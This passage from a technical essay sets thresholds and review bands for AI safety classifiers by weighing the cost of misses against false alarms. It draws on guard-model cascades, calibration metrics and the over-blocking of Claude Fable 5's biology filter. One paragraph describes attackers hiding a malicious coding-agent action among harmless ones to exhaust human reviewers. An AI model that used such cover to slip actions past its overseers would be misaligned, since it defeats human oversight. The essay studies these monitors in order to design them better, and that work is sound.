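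There should be no escalation band if a review costs more than r ÷ (1 + r). This is the expected cost of either automatic action at the cutoff, where that cost is highest. The limit is 0.5 at r = 1 and 0.95 at r = 20. Tortorella tested seven sets of costs on the diabetes data, with the same review cost throughout. Four sets produced no band, because sending cases to review would have given up the large benefits of correct automatic decisions. In the other three, the band widened from 0.20–0.25 to 0.10–0.90 as error costs rose.

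### When reviewers are scarce

The team in the example may not be able to handle 5,800 reviews a day. It should then start with the requests for which a review saves the most, which are those where even the cheaper automatic action has a high expected cost. At r = 20, the savings after paying for the review are:

| Probability of harm | Requests | Saving per review | Total saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
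| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 700 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 800 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |

A team that can do 1,500 reviews should take the requests with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30. This achieves 53% of the possible saving with 26% of the reviews. The operator can get the same result by treating a review as if it cost 0.5 false alarms, which narrows the escalation band to 0.025–0.5.

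Many systems instead escalate the requests the classifier is least certain about, those with p closest to 0.5. This is right only when r is near 1. With 800 reviews at r = 20, reviewing the requests closest to 0.5 saves 280 a day, while reviewing only requests with p = 0.10 saves 560.

### When reviewers make mistakes

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the edges of the band when reviewing a harmful item and reviewing a harmless one have different costs. These also work for a fallible reviewer. If the reviewer lets through a share m of harmful items and blocks a share f of harmless ones, reviewing a harmful item costs c + r × m and reviewing a harmless one costs c + f. The edges become

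lower edge = (c + f) ÷ (r × (1 − m) + f)

upper edge = (1 − c − f) ÷ (1 − f + r × m).

The upper edge now depends on r as well, since a reviewer can turn a correct flag into a miss. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. At r = 20, the lower edge rises only slightly, from 0.010 to 0.014, but the upper edge drops from 0.8 to 0.25, so the filter should block requests with p = 0.30 or 0.70 without review. With these reviewers, the old band costs 4,123 a day and the corrected one costs 3,661. The reviewers are still worth having, but their errors remove about half of the benefit that perfect reviewers would bring.

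A reviewer's error rate may also rise with the number of reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studies a guard that decides whether a coding agent's actions can go ahead or need a person's approval. The test set has 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult. Allowing an action that should have been blocked costs 50 times as much as escalating a safe one. At these costs, when Claude Haiku scores the unclear cases, the lowest-cost policy is to escalate everything, if the reviewer is always right.

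Turan then simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is fully reliable up to a set number of reviews, their capacity, and loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 50, escalating every action lets through 39% of dangerous actions, while escalating 72% of actions lets through 22%. With a capacity of 10, escalating every action lets through 69%, and the best policy, which escalates 64% of actions, lets through 56%. Attackers can exploit the fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeds 40% of the time against a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, and never against one that escalates 26%.

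These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. They still point to a gap in the band formula, which treats c as fixed. If reviewers tire, each additional review makes the others less reliable, and an operator should add that loss to c. The 4,000 requests with p = 0.02 would be the first large group to drop out of the band, because reviewing them saves only 0.2 each even with a perfect reviewer.

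### Guard models as reviewers

The reviewer can also be a stronger guard model. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that escalating to human reviewers instead takes human effort and makes the system's reliability depend on how well they review rather than on a larger model's accuracy. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, finds that Google DeepMind and OpenAI, like Anthropic, use a low-compute screen before a stronger judge. To guard against biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI runs a fast topic classifier, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user can see the answer.

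The savings in computation can be large. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed in *SafeRoute* that a small guard handles many inputs reliably and only a small fraction need a large one. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tests 18 guard models on 10 benchmarks. After calibration, a model with 2 billion parameters that passed uncertain cases to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% less cost. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini uses the small classifier's result when its score is below a lower cutoff or above an upper one, and calls a language model for scores in between. It called the language model for less than 10% of inputs and had a lower miss rate than the language model alone. In one configuration it cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

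Accuracy alone is not enough to choose a band when r is far from 1. In the running example, one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 errors a day, which equals the daily number of harmful requests.

A cascade also needs a first model with informative scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that reasons before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, leaving almost none in between for a cutoff or a band to separate. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports seven set-ups with prompted language models whose confidence signals were so weak that a fixed break-even rule deferred every ticket. Calibration can reduce unnecessary deferrals. The smallest *UniGuard* (2026) model decided about three quarters of test cases on its own when trained with a calibration term, and about two fifths when trained without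 it.

Because a call to a guard model costs so little compared with a false alarm, the second model's errors largely determine where the band should end. Blocking all 400 requests with p = 0.95 causes 20 false alarms. If the second model clears all 20 harmless requests but also lets through one of the 380 harmful ones, then at r = 20 that miss cancels the benefit of avoiding the false alarms. If a call costs 0.001 false alarms and the second model wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, screening the 93,800 requests in the bottom group is worthwhile only if the second model catches at least 52 of the 80 harmful ones. The first model scored all 80 as almost certainly safe, and a second model trained on similar data may well miss the same requests.

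Keeping the first classifier's score in the final decision can limit the damage when the second classifier is wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a two-stage system that bases its final decision on the average of the two classifiers' scores (as log-odds) instead of the second score alone.

Another option is to escalate only the inputs where the second model is likely to help. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to predict how much more probability the stronger model would give to the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, the first model correctly rated a wrist scan report as low-stakes, but escalating by uncertainty sent the report to the stronger model, which was almost certain that it was high-stakes. In another, the first model confidently misjudged a question about damaging someone's car, so escalating by uncertainty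 did not send it on, even though the stronger model got it right.

Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets. With an escalation budget of 35% of inputs, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain inputs. When the second model was worse overall than the first, their method still found inputs on which the second model helped, but only a few. Their measure of benefit weights corrected misses and corrected false alarms equally. An operator with r = 20 would have to weight gains on harmful inputs 20 times as heavily before using the measure to decide what to escalate.

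## Finding the costs

A cutoff is easy to calculate from the cost ratio r, but someone has to estimate r first, usually with decent evidence about false alarms and very little about misses. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since in the running example one cutoff is best for every ratio from 9 to 49, but an operator needs to know whether r is closer to 5 or to 500.

### What belongs in each cost

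The most direct cost of a false alarm is lost work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that divert flagged requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off these safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. False alarms can also drive users away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models says users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. False alarms can hinder research too. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts.

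These costs are uneven. A user may lose a minute rephrasing after a first refusal, but may stop being a customer after a tenth. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that under 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards on average, though the share was presumably far higher for biologists.

The cost of a miss has three factors:

cost of a miss = chance that the answer leads to real harm × severity of that harm × share that other safeguards fail to stop.

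The first factor should include only harm that wouldn't have happened without the answer. If a library book has the same information, a miss adds little harm. Anthropic is concerned that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Other safeguards can stop some of the harm after the filter fails. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's risk assessment for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence alongside the classifiers. VKTR reports that Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and outputs for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several requests. An operator should count only the filter's misses that these measures catch, since a request that gets past the filter may get past them too. Extra safeguards also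 have drawbacks. For example, some evaluators withheld proprietary prompts from Fable 5 because of the retention policy.

Suppose a false alarm wastes six minutes (0.1 hours) of a user's time. Without other safeguards, one miss in 1,000 would lead to real harm, which is as bad on average as 4,000 lost hours. Those safeguards prevent half of this harm. The average cost of a miss is then 0.001 × 4,000 × 0.5 = 2 hours, so the cost ratio r is 2 / 0.1 = 20.

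### Why one ratio rarely fits every harm

All these factors vary between categories of harm. A missed insult will probably reach its target but does limited damage, whereas a missed request for help with a pathogen will probably come to nothing but could contribute to mass deaths.

Using one ratio for both categories can raise the total cost considerably. Suppose half of the running example's traffic belongs to a mild category with r = 2 and half to a grave one with r = 200, with the same mix of probabilities in each. The best single cutoff is 0.0098, which corresponds to the average ratio of 101, and it gives a daily cost equivalent to 13,360 false alarms. Separate cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.005 reduce that to 11,105. The whole difference comes from the mild category, where the single cutoff raises false alarms from 55 to 2,640 to prevent 165 misses, which are equivalent to 330 false alarms.

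The ratio can also differ between users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted institutions a less restricted service, and the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Anthropic's separate verification programs for life scientists and security teams. Vetting lowers the probability that a user's request is harmful, which changes p but not r. The ratio is lower for these users because a false alarm has a higher cost for a working biologist than for a curious student.

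### Estimating the costs directly

The calculation in hours is an example of direct estimation. People can challenge each factor separately, and an operator can measure much of the cost of false alarms from retries, complaints and cancellations.

The weak point in estimating the cost ratio is the chance that a miss leads to severe harm, which hardly anyone can observe. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk of Mythos Preview helping non-experts make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". That description could fit both one in a thousand and one in a million, and the resulting cost ratios would differ by a factor of 1,000. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk for a later model relies largely on subjective evidence, and calls for independent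 verification.

Even moderate uncertainty in these estimates can change the cutoff considerably. In the example above, if one miss in 100 leads to harm rather than one in 1,000, r rises to 200 and the cutoff falls from 0.048 to 0.005. If instead other safeguards stop 90% of the harm rather than half, r is 4 and the cutoff is 0.20.

### Asking how many false alarms a miss is worth

An operator can skip the estimates and ask people how many false alarms they would accept to stop one miss. Their answer is r.

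Doctors answer a version of this question in decision curve analysis, a method that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of cancer reaches 10% is accepting nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so r = (1 − t) ÷ t = 9. The method then scores a test by its net benefit:

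net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where N is the number of people tested. For a safety filter, true positives are harmful items caught, and t ÷ (1 − t) is 1 ÷ r. At r = 20, the 0.048 cutoff in the running example catches 840 harmful requests and raises 1,360 false alarms, which count as 68. Its net benefit is 772 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0077, as if it caught 772 harmful requests a day with no false alarms. The corresponding figure is about 585 for a cutoff of 0.50, zero for flagging nothing and −3,950 for flagging everything. Net benefit ranks filters in the same order as expected cost, because expected cost = r × (base rate − net benefit).

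A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t. If reasonable doctors would order a biopsy at thresholds from 5% to 25%, r is between 3 and 19. If one test has the highest net benefit over that whole range, doctors can choose it without agreeing on a threshold. If the curves cross within it, the choice depends on t.

When people are asked for a cost ratio, their answer depends on which miss they imagine. Someone who thinks of the worst case will give too high a ratio, because most misses in the same category do far less damage. Few people can reliably judge whether a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms or 5,000. Asking in two ways exposes some mistakes. For example, someone who would accept 20 false alarms to prevent one miss, but would flag only above a 10% probability, has given a ratio of 20 in the first answer and 9 in the second.

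Operators can estimate r more easily by judging specific changes to the cutoff. In the running example, lowering the cutoff from 0.20 to 0.048 prevents 100 misses and adds 900 false alarms, or nine per miss prevented. Lowering it further to 0.0099 prevents another 80 misses and adds 3,920 false alarms, or 49 per miss prevented. An operator who would accept the first change but not the second has an r between 9 and 49, which is precise enough to set the cutoff.

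### Reading the ratio off a cutoff

If a filter is already running, its cutoff t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) ÷ t. This method takes no new judgement, but it works only if the scores are calibrated and someone chose the cutoff with the costs in mind.

An early language-model filter shows how misleading the result can be. In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, began a project to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier, which they trained partly on examples that contractors wrote to fool it. The filter rejected any sentence that scored above the cutoff, and the model then wrote another. Their four versions had cutoffs between 0.174% and 0.208%, which imply values of r from about 574 to 480. The last, with a cutoff of 0.18% (implied r of 555), missed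 2 of 2,447 injurious completions and rejected 24.5% of harmless ones.

Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest cutoff that barely affected the quality of the stories, so those ratios don't measure how bad Redwood thought an injury was. They had people compare filtered and unfiltered text, and required the lower 95% confidence limit on the preference for filtered text to stay above 48%, where 50% means no loss. They could set the cutoff so low because a false alarm led to little more than another attempt by the model.

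The scores weren't reliable probabilities either. Ziegler and colleagues repeated injurious training examples up to five times and counted "unsure" labels as injurious, and both choices tend to raise scores. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes an earlier demo with a cutoff of "10% chance of injury", which would imply r = 9 if the scores were calibrated. But Shlegeris calls that classifier "extremely uncalibrated" and notes that the real chance of injury at the cutoff was much lower, so the implied ratio was much higher than 9.

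The error counts support a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on calibration. On the test set, the last version rejected about 23,900 harmless completions and caught 2,445 injurious ones. Anyone who preferred this filter to none must have considered a miss at least about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Some developers use a "cost" only to tune a classifier. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, train a classifier to recognise positions where a robot arm would hit something. With equal weights on the two errors, it labels 77 unsafe training samples safe (misses) and 82 safe ones unsafe (false alarms). They then raise the weight on misses to 6.92, the smallest value they find that meets their condition for eliminating misses on the training samples. This increases false alarms to 387.

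The weight of 6.92 depends on the layout of the samples, so the researchers check it again whenever obstacles change, even though a collision is no worse than before. A weight of 5.324 left one miss and 326 false alarms. Raising it to 6.92 eliminated the miss but added 61 false alarms. On these samples, preferring 6.92 makes sense only if a miss is at least 61 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a much higher ratio than the weight itself.

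### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In its August post, the company explains that it expected many false alarms, but that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic" and malicious users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. An Anthropic representative gave a similar reason at launch in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) and accepted that the filter might block some benign requests at first.

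Blocking nearly everything implies a very high cost ratio r, at least (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the probability that the least suspicious blocked request is harmful. If p is one in a million, r must be at least about a million. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, a miss must then be at least as bad as wasting about 83,000 hours, or 42 years of full-time work. That would be absurd for a missed insult, but it could be justified if a miss had even a small chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack.

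Complaints began immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on benign science questions among longtime users' concerns. Constantin writes that the blocking became a running joke.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but it still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

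A classifier that separates requests better raises fewer false alarms at the same r, so the drop doesn't show that Anthropic now considers a miss less serious. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign from dual-use requests and also blocks less of the "safety margin", content that is very likely benign. The post gives no error rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The 85% drop is also in all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones.

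Rerouting is a reason to lower the cutoff because it lowers the cost of each false alarm. A user whose harmless question goes to an older model still gets an answer. Suppose that answer is worth 80% of Fable 5's. A false alarm then costs 0.2 times as much as a refusal, so r rises from 20 to 100 and the best cutoff in the running example falls from 0.048 to 0.0099. The filter flags 6,200 requests a day instead of 2,200, but the daily cost, measured in refusals of harmless requests, falls from 4,560 to 2,656.

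This discount varies by user. An older model may answer a question about cholesterol just as well, but it is no use to an evaluator who wants to test Fable 5. It also doesn't fully replace the stronger model in drug development, where Anthropic combined Mythos and Opus models for the work in *Claude accelerates protein design*.

A fallback model can also help a malicious user a little. If it gives a tenth of the harmful help, a correct flag costs 2 when a miss costs 20, and r is (20 − 2) ÷ 0.2 = 90 instead of 100. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the fallback at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't complete the high-risk requests. By August it was Opus 5. A better fallback model lowers the cost of false alarms, but an operator has to check that it doesn't also make correct flags less effective.

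### When people disagree about r

A biologist who loses a day's work to a false alarm and a security team that would have to answer for an attack will probably disagree about the ratio of the two error costs. They should first find out which part of the cost they disagree about. Evidence can narrow a dispute about how often misses lead to harm or what other safeguards catch, but it won't settle how many lost days of work are as bad as one death.

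If the dispute remains, the operator can use a range of ratios and report the regret at each end. Regret is the extra cost of a cutoff compared with the best cutoff for a given ratio. The table gives the daily regret in the running example, measured in false alarms, when one side believes r is 5 and the other believes it is 100.

| Cutoff | Regret if r = 5 | Regret if r = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 400 | 27,830 |
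| 0.20 | 0 | 13,180 |
| 0.048 | 400 | 4,080 |
| 0.0099 | 3,920 | 0 |

Both sides can discard 0.50, which is never better than 0.048 in this range. The 0.20 cutoff is ideal if r is 5 but doubles the cost if r is 100. Of the remaining two, 0.0099 has a slightly smaller worst-case regret, but 0.048 looks safer in percentage terms. It adds 23% to the lowest possible cost if r is 5 and 31% if r is 100, while 0.0099 more than triples the cost if r is 5. Using the midpoint, r = 52.5, would select 0.0099 without showing how the cutoffs compare at either end of the range. The two sides can now focus on a narrower question, whether a miss is worse than 49 false alarms.

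If the people setting the error costs can't agree on how bad a miss is, they can cap the miss rate instead, although the cap they choose will also imply a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm.

Reviewers can make the disagreement less important. If reviewers make no mistakes and each review costs as much as 0.2 false alarms, the escalation band from 0.01 to 0.8 costs 1,580 a day when r is 5 and 9,180 when r is 100. The best cutoffs without reviewers cost 1,760 and 13,280, so both sides would prefer the band to any cutoff in the table.

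## Calibrating the scores, and whether to put costs into training

The cutoffs and escalation bands above require calibrated probabilities. Raw scores from guard models are often far from calibrated, so an operator has to correct them, and the correction has to be accurate near the cutoff set by the cost ratio r. Some developers instead build r into training, so that the model already leans toward the less serious error. The main evidence on that approach comes from image classifiers, and it favours training without costs and applying them afterwards.

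### Three calibration models

A developer fits a calibration model on labelled items that played no part in training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of harm, s, by a single number T:

calibrated probability = sigmoid(s ÷ T).

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. At T = 2, a raw 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a raw 0.001 becomes 0.03. Neural networks usually need a temperature above 1 because they tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence arises because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by making the predictions more extreme.

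The developer picks the T with the lowest log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy search, because the loss is a convex function of 1/T. Their formula for its slope leads to a simple procedure:

1. For a trial value of T, compute the log loss on the labelled items.
2. Compute the log loss to expect if the model's probabilities at that T were correct.
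3. If the actual loss is higher than the expected loss, the model is overconfident, so raise T. If it is lower, reduce T. Stop when the two match.

The search for T fails if every labelled item is on the correct side of 0.5, which can easily happen with a small sample. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every predicted probability toward 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, or adding a small penalty to the fit.

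Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it leaves accuracy at that cutoff unchanged. This often-cited advantage applies only at r = 1, where the cutoff is 0.5. At r = 20 the cutoff is 0.048, and scaling with T = 2 raises a raw score of 0.0025 to that level. Calibration can therefore change many decisions when costs are unequal.

For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a wrong base rate. When 1% of items are harmful, Lek and colleagues' sigmoid conversion gives 0.5 to requests that should get 0.01, and no temperature moves that score. Platt scaling can make this correction because it has a second parameter:

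calibrated probability = sigmoid(a × s + b).

The developer fits a and b by logistic regression, again minimising log loss. In this example the right values would be a = 1 and b = −4.6, which together divide the odds of harm by 99.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function of the score that is closest to the labels in squared error, without assuming a particular curve. The fitting procedure sorts the items by score and labels each harmful item 1 and each harmless item 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, repeating until no value decreases. The labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Histogram binning, a simpler method, fixes the groups in advance and uses the share of harmful items in each.

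Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than the other two methods. If the lowest-scoring labelled items are all harmless, it also gives them a probability of exactly zero. The filter would then allow requests with similarly low scores even if a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of how far probabilities are from frequencies is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, divide the items into bins by predicted probability, take the gap in each bin, and average the gaps:

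ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share harmful − average probability|.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) use this version with 15 equal-width bins in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. Guo and colleagues instead bin items by the model's confidence in the label it chose, and compare that confidence with the share of correct labels. A request with a 0.03 probability of harm and one with 0.97 then fall in the same bin, so overconfidence about safe verdicts can cancel underconfidence about unsafe ones. For high-risk uses, they also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

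### How well guard models are calibrated

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others on seven public datasets. The table gives averages for six of the models.

| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |
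| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best average of all 13 models on both measures, but it has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE is 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3.

Llama Guard 4 shows why one summary metric isn't enough. Its ECE is slightly better than Qwen3Guard's, but its log loss is more than three times as high, and far above the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so Llama Guard 4 must be making some that ECE largely averages away. Those mistakes matter to an operator with a low cutoff, because a harmful request that scores 0.0001 gets through at almost any r.

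Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), tested nine earlier guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge). Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Calibration was worse under attack. On prompts that included jailbreaks, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can classify attacks well and still give probabilities that are too inaccurate for setting a cutoff.

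Part of the trouble is that guards' scores for a response also reflect how safe the prompt is. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues found the same fault in newer models. Pairing the same safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones raised Qwen3Guard's probability of an unsafe response by 0.39 on average and LLaDA-Guard's by 0.10.

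Liu and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the scores by fitting a temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applying it to the rest. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average over all the prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. The XSTest temperature made MD-Judge's calibration worse, raising its average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, worked better on prompts. It scores a blank input, then divides each label's probability by the probability that label got for the blank. This helped most of the guards but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. The increase occurred because WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of harm by 199 for every input. With a cutoff of 0.5, that has the same effect as setting r to 199. As a result, WildGuard's ECE fell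 to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. An operator who wants such a shift should base it on error costs and apply it separately from calibration.

The wording of the instructions also affects the scores. Weng and colleagues gave seven general-purpose vision-language models 15 versions of the same instruction to label an input safe or unsafe. The probability a model assigned to an input being unsafe had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the 15 versions, depending on the model and benchmark. Shifts of that size could move many inputs across a cutoff of 0.048 in either direction. With a typical prompt, the model's confidence also exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

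Averaging the 15 scores gave a lower log loss than even the best single prompt in 13 of 14 comparisons, and averaging three prompts achieved about 60% of the typical improvement. With labelled data the answer changed. Choosing one prompt and fitting a calibration model to it worked best on new examples from the same benchmark, but on a different benchmark the calibrated average usually did better:

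| Scoring method | ECE, same benchmark | ECE, other benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 15 prompts, uncalibrated | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| One prompt, calibrated | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 4.9% | 9.7% |

Neither calibrated method kept its false-alarm rate across benchmarks. Weng and colleagues set the cutoffs to flag 5% of safe inputs on the first benchmark, but on the second the same cutoffs flagged 19.5% with one prompt and 17.4% with the average.

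These models weren't dedicated guards, and benchmarks don't have the same mix of harmful and harmless items as ordinary traffic. About 40% of the items in Weng and colleagues' two test sets are unsafe, while one of Lek and colleagues' seven datasets contains only harmless prompts. The ECE figures are therefore good evidence that guard scores need calibrating, but they provide little evidence about whether a score of 0.001 is right.

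### Why a low cutoff is harder

ECE weights each bin by the number of items in it and counts a gap of 0.01 the same wherever it occurs. Suppose the classifier in the running example reports 0.002 instead of 0.02 for the group of 4,000 requests and is right about all the others. The ECE is 0.0007. But at r = 100, where the cutoff is 0.0099, the filter now allows those requests, 80 of which are harmful, and the daily cost rises by 31%, from 13,280 to 17,360. If the classifier instead reports 0.0089 for the bottom group, whose true figure is about 0.0009, the ECE is ten times as large, but no decision changes at r = 100 because 0.0089 is still below the cutoff.

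Wide bins can hide the error. With 15 equal-width bins, the first runs from 0 to 0.067 and contains 97,800 of the 100,000 requests. If the classifier reports 0.002 for the 4,000 requests and slightly overstates the bottom group, at 0.0016, the two errors cancel and the measured ECE is practically zero.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a gap should count in proportion to how close the prediction is to certainty. They prove that a dataset with even one wrong prediction can have an ECE below 1/N, where N is the number of items, and an unlimited amount of overconfidence by their own measure. That measure, the calibrated size ratio, is

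(1 ÷ N) × sum over wrong predictions of 1 ÷ (1 − confidence).

The ratio averages 1 if the probabilities are calibrated. A ratio of 10 means the errors would be normal for a calibrated dataset ten times the size. For the classifier that reports 0.002 instead of 0.02, the ratio is 1.36, about 3.4 standard deviations above 1, so it reveals an error that barely affects ECE. But that calculation uses labels for all 100,000 requests. With labels for a random 10,000, the same ratio would be only about one standard deviation above 1, which could easily be chance.

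No choice of metric gets around this shortage of harmful examples. At r = 1,000 the cutoff is about 0.001, and an operator who wants to allow a group of requests has to know that fewer than one in a thousand is harmful. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives the number of labelled items needed to show this with 95% confidence if none of them turns out to be harmful:

| r | Cutoff | Labelled items needed, none harmful |
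|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 62 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 302 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 2,998 |

The requirement of roughly 3 × r labels is a minimum, because it assumes the sample contains no harmful items. At r = 1,000, one harmful item raises it from about 3,000 labels to about 4,700. Even a group with a true share of 0.0005, half the cutoff, would produce at least one harmful item in 78% of samples of 3,000. The bottom group in the running example is harder to place below the cutoff, because its share of about 0.00085 is closer to 0.001. The operator would need around 110,000 labels for an even chance of showing that it belongs there, which is more than the number of requests the group receives in a day.

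Labelling mistakes also matter more here. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless item in 1,000 as harmful, a group with no harmful requests will appear to be right at the cutoff. At r = 1, the same error rate would be too small to notice.

An operator will need fewer labels if it concentrates them on requests that score near the cutoff. Selecting by score doesn't change the share of harmful items at each score, so the estimates remain valid as long as the operator chooses randomly within each score range. Temperature and Platt scaling also need fewer labels because they use the whole range of scores, but they assume that the true log-odds are a linear function of the raw ones. Data between 0.05 and 0.95 may fit a line well without showing whether it still holds at 0.001. Isotonic regression doesn't assume linearity, but it may estimate a probability of zero. I don't expect any of the three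 methods to settle a dispute about r = 1,000 without thousands of labels from scores near 0.001.

### Putting the costs into training

A developer can put r into the training by multiplying the loss on every harmful example by a weight w. Repeating each harmful example w times does much the same. If the true probability of harm is q, the prediction with the lowest weighted loss is

weighted prediction = w × q ÷ (w × q + 1 − q).

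At w = 20, a request with a true probability of 0.10 should get an output of 0.69. The output reaches 0.5 when the true probability q is 1 ÷ (1 + w), so a model with w = r and a cutoff of 0.5 should make the same decisions as an unweighted model with a cutoff of 1 ÷ (1 + r). If training has worked as intended, a weighted output of p corresponds to a true probability of p ÷ (p + w × (1 − p)).

In theory, then, the two approaches differ only in what the model learns during training. Many developers expect weighting to help because it focuses training on the mistakes that people care about. The economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design*, using a neural network that sorted 91,324 chest X-rays by disease and a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

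In most tests, Autor and colleagues gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one set of models with those weights and another without them, then applied the many-class version of the formula above to the second set's predictions. They ran each set-up five times. They scored both approaches on the weighted loss, which the weighted models were trained to minimise, and on classification utility, which counts correct labels and gives more credit for the class with the extra weight.

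| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
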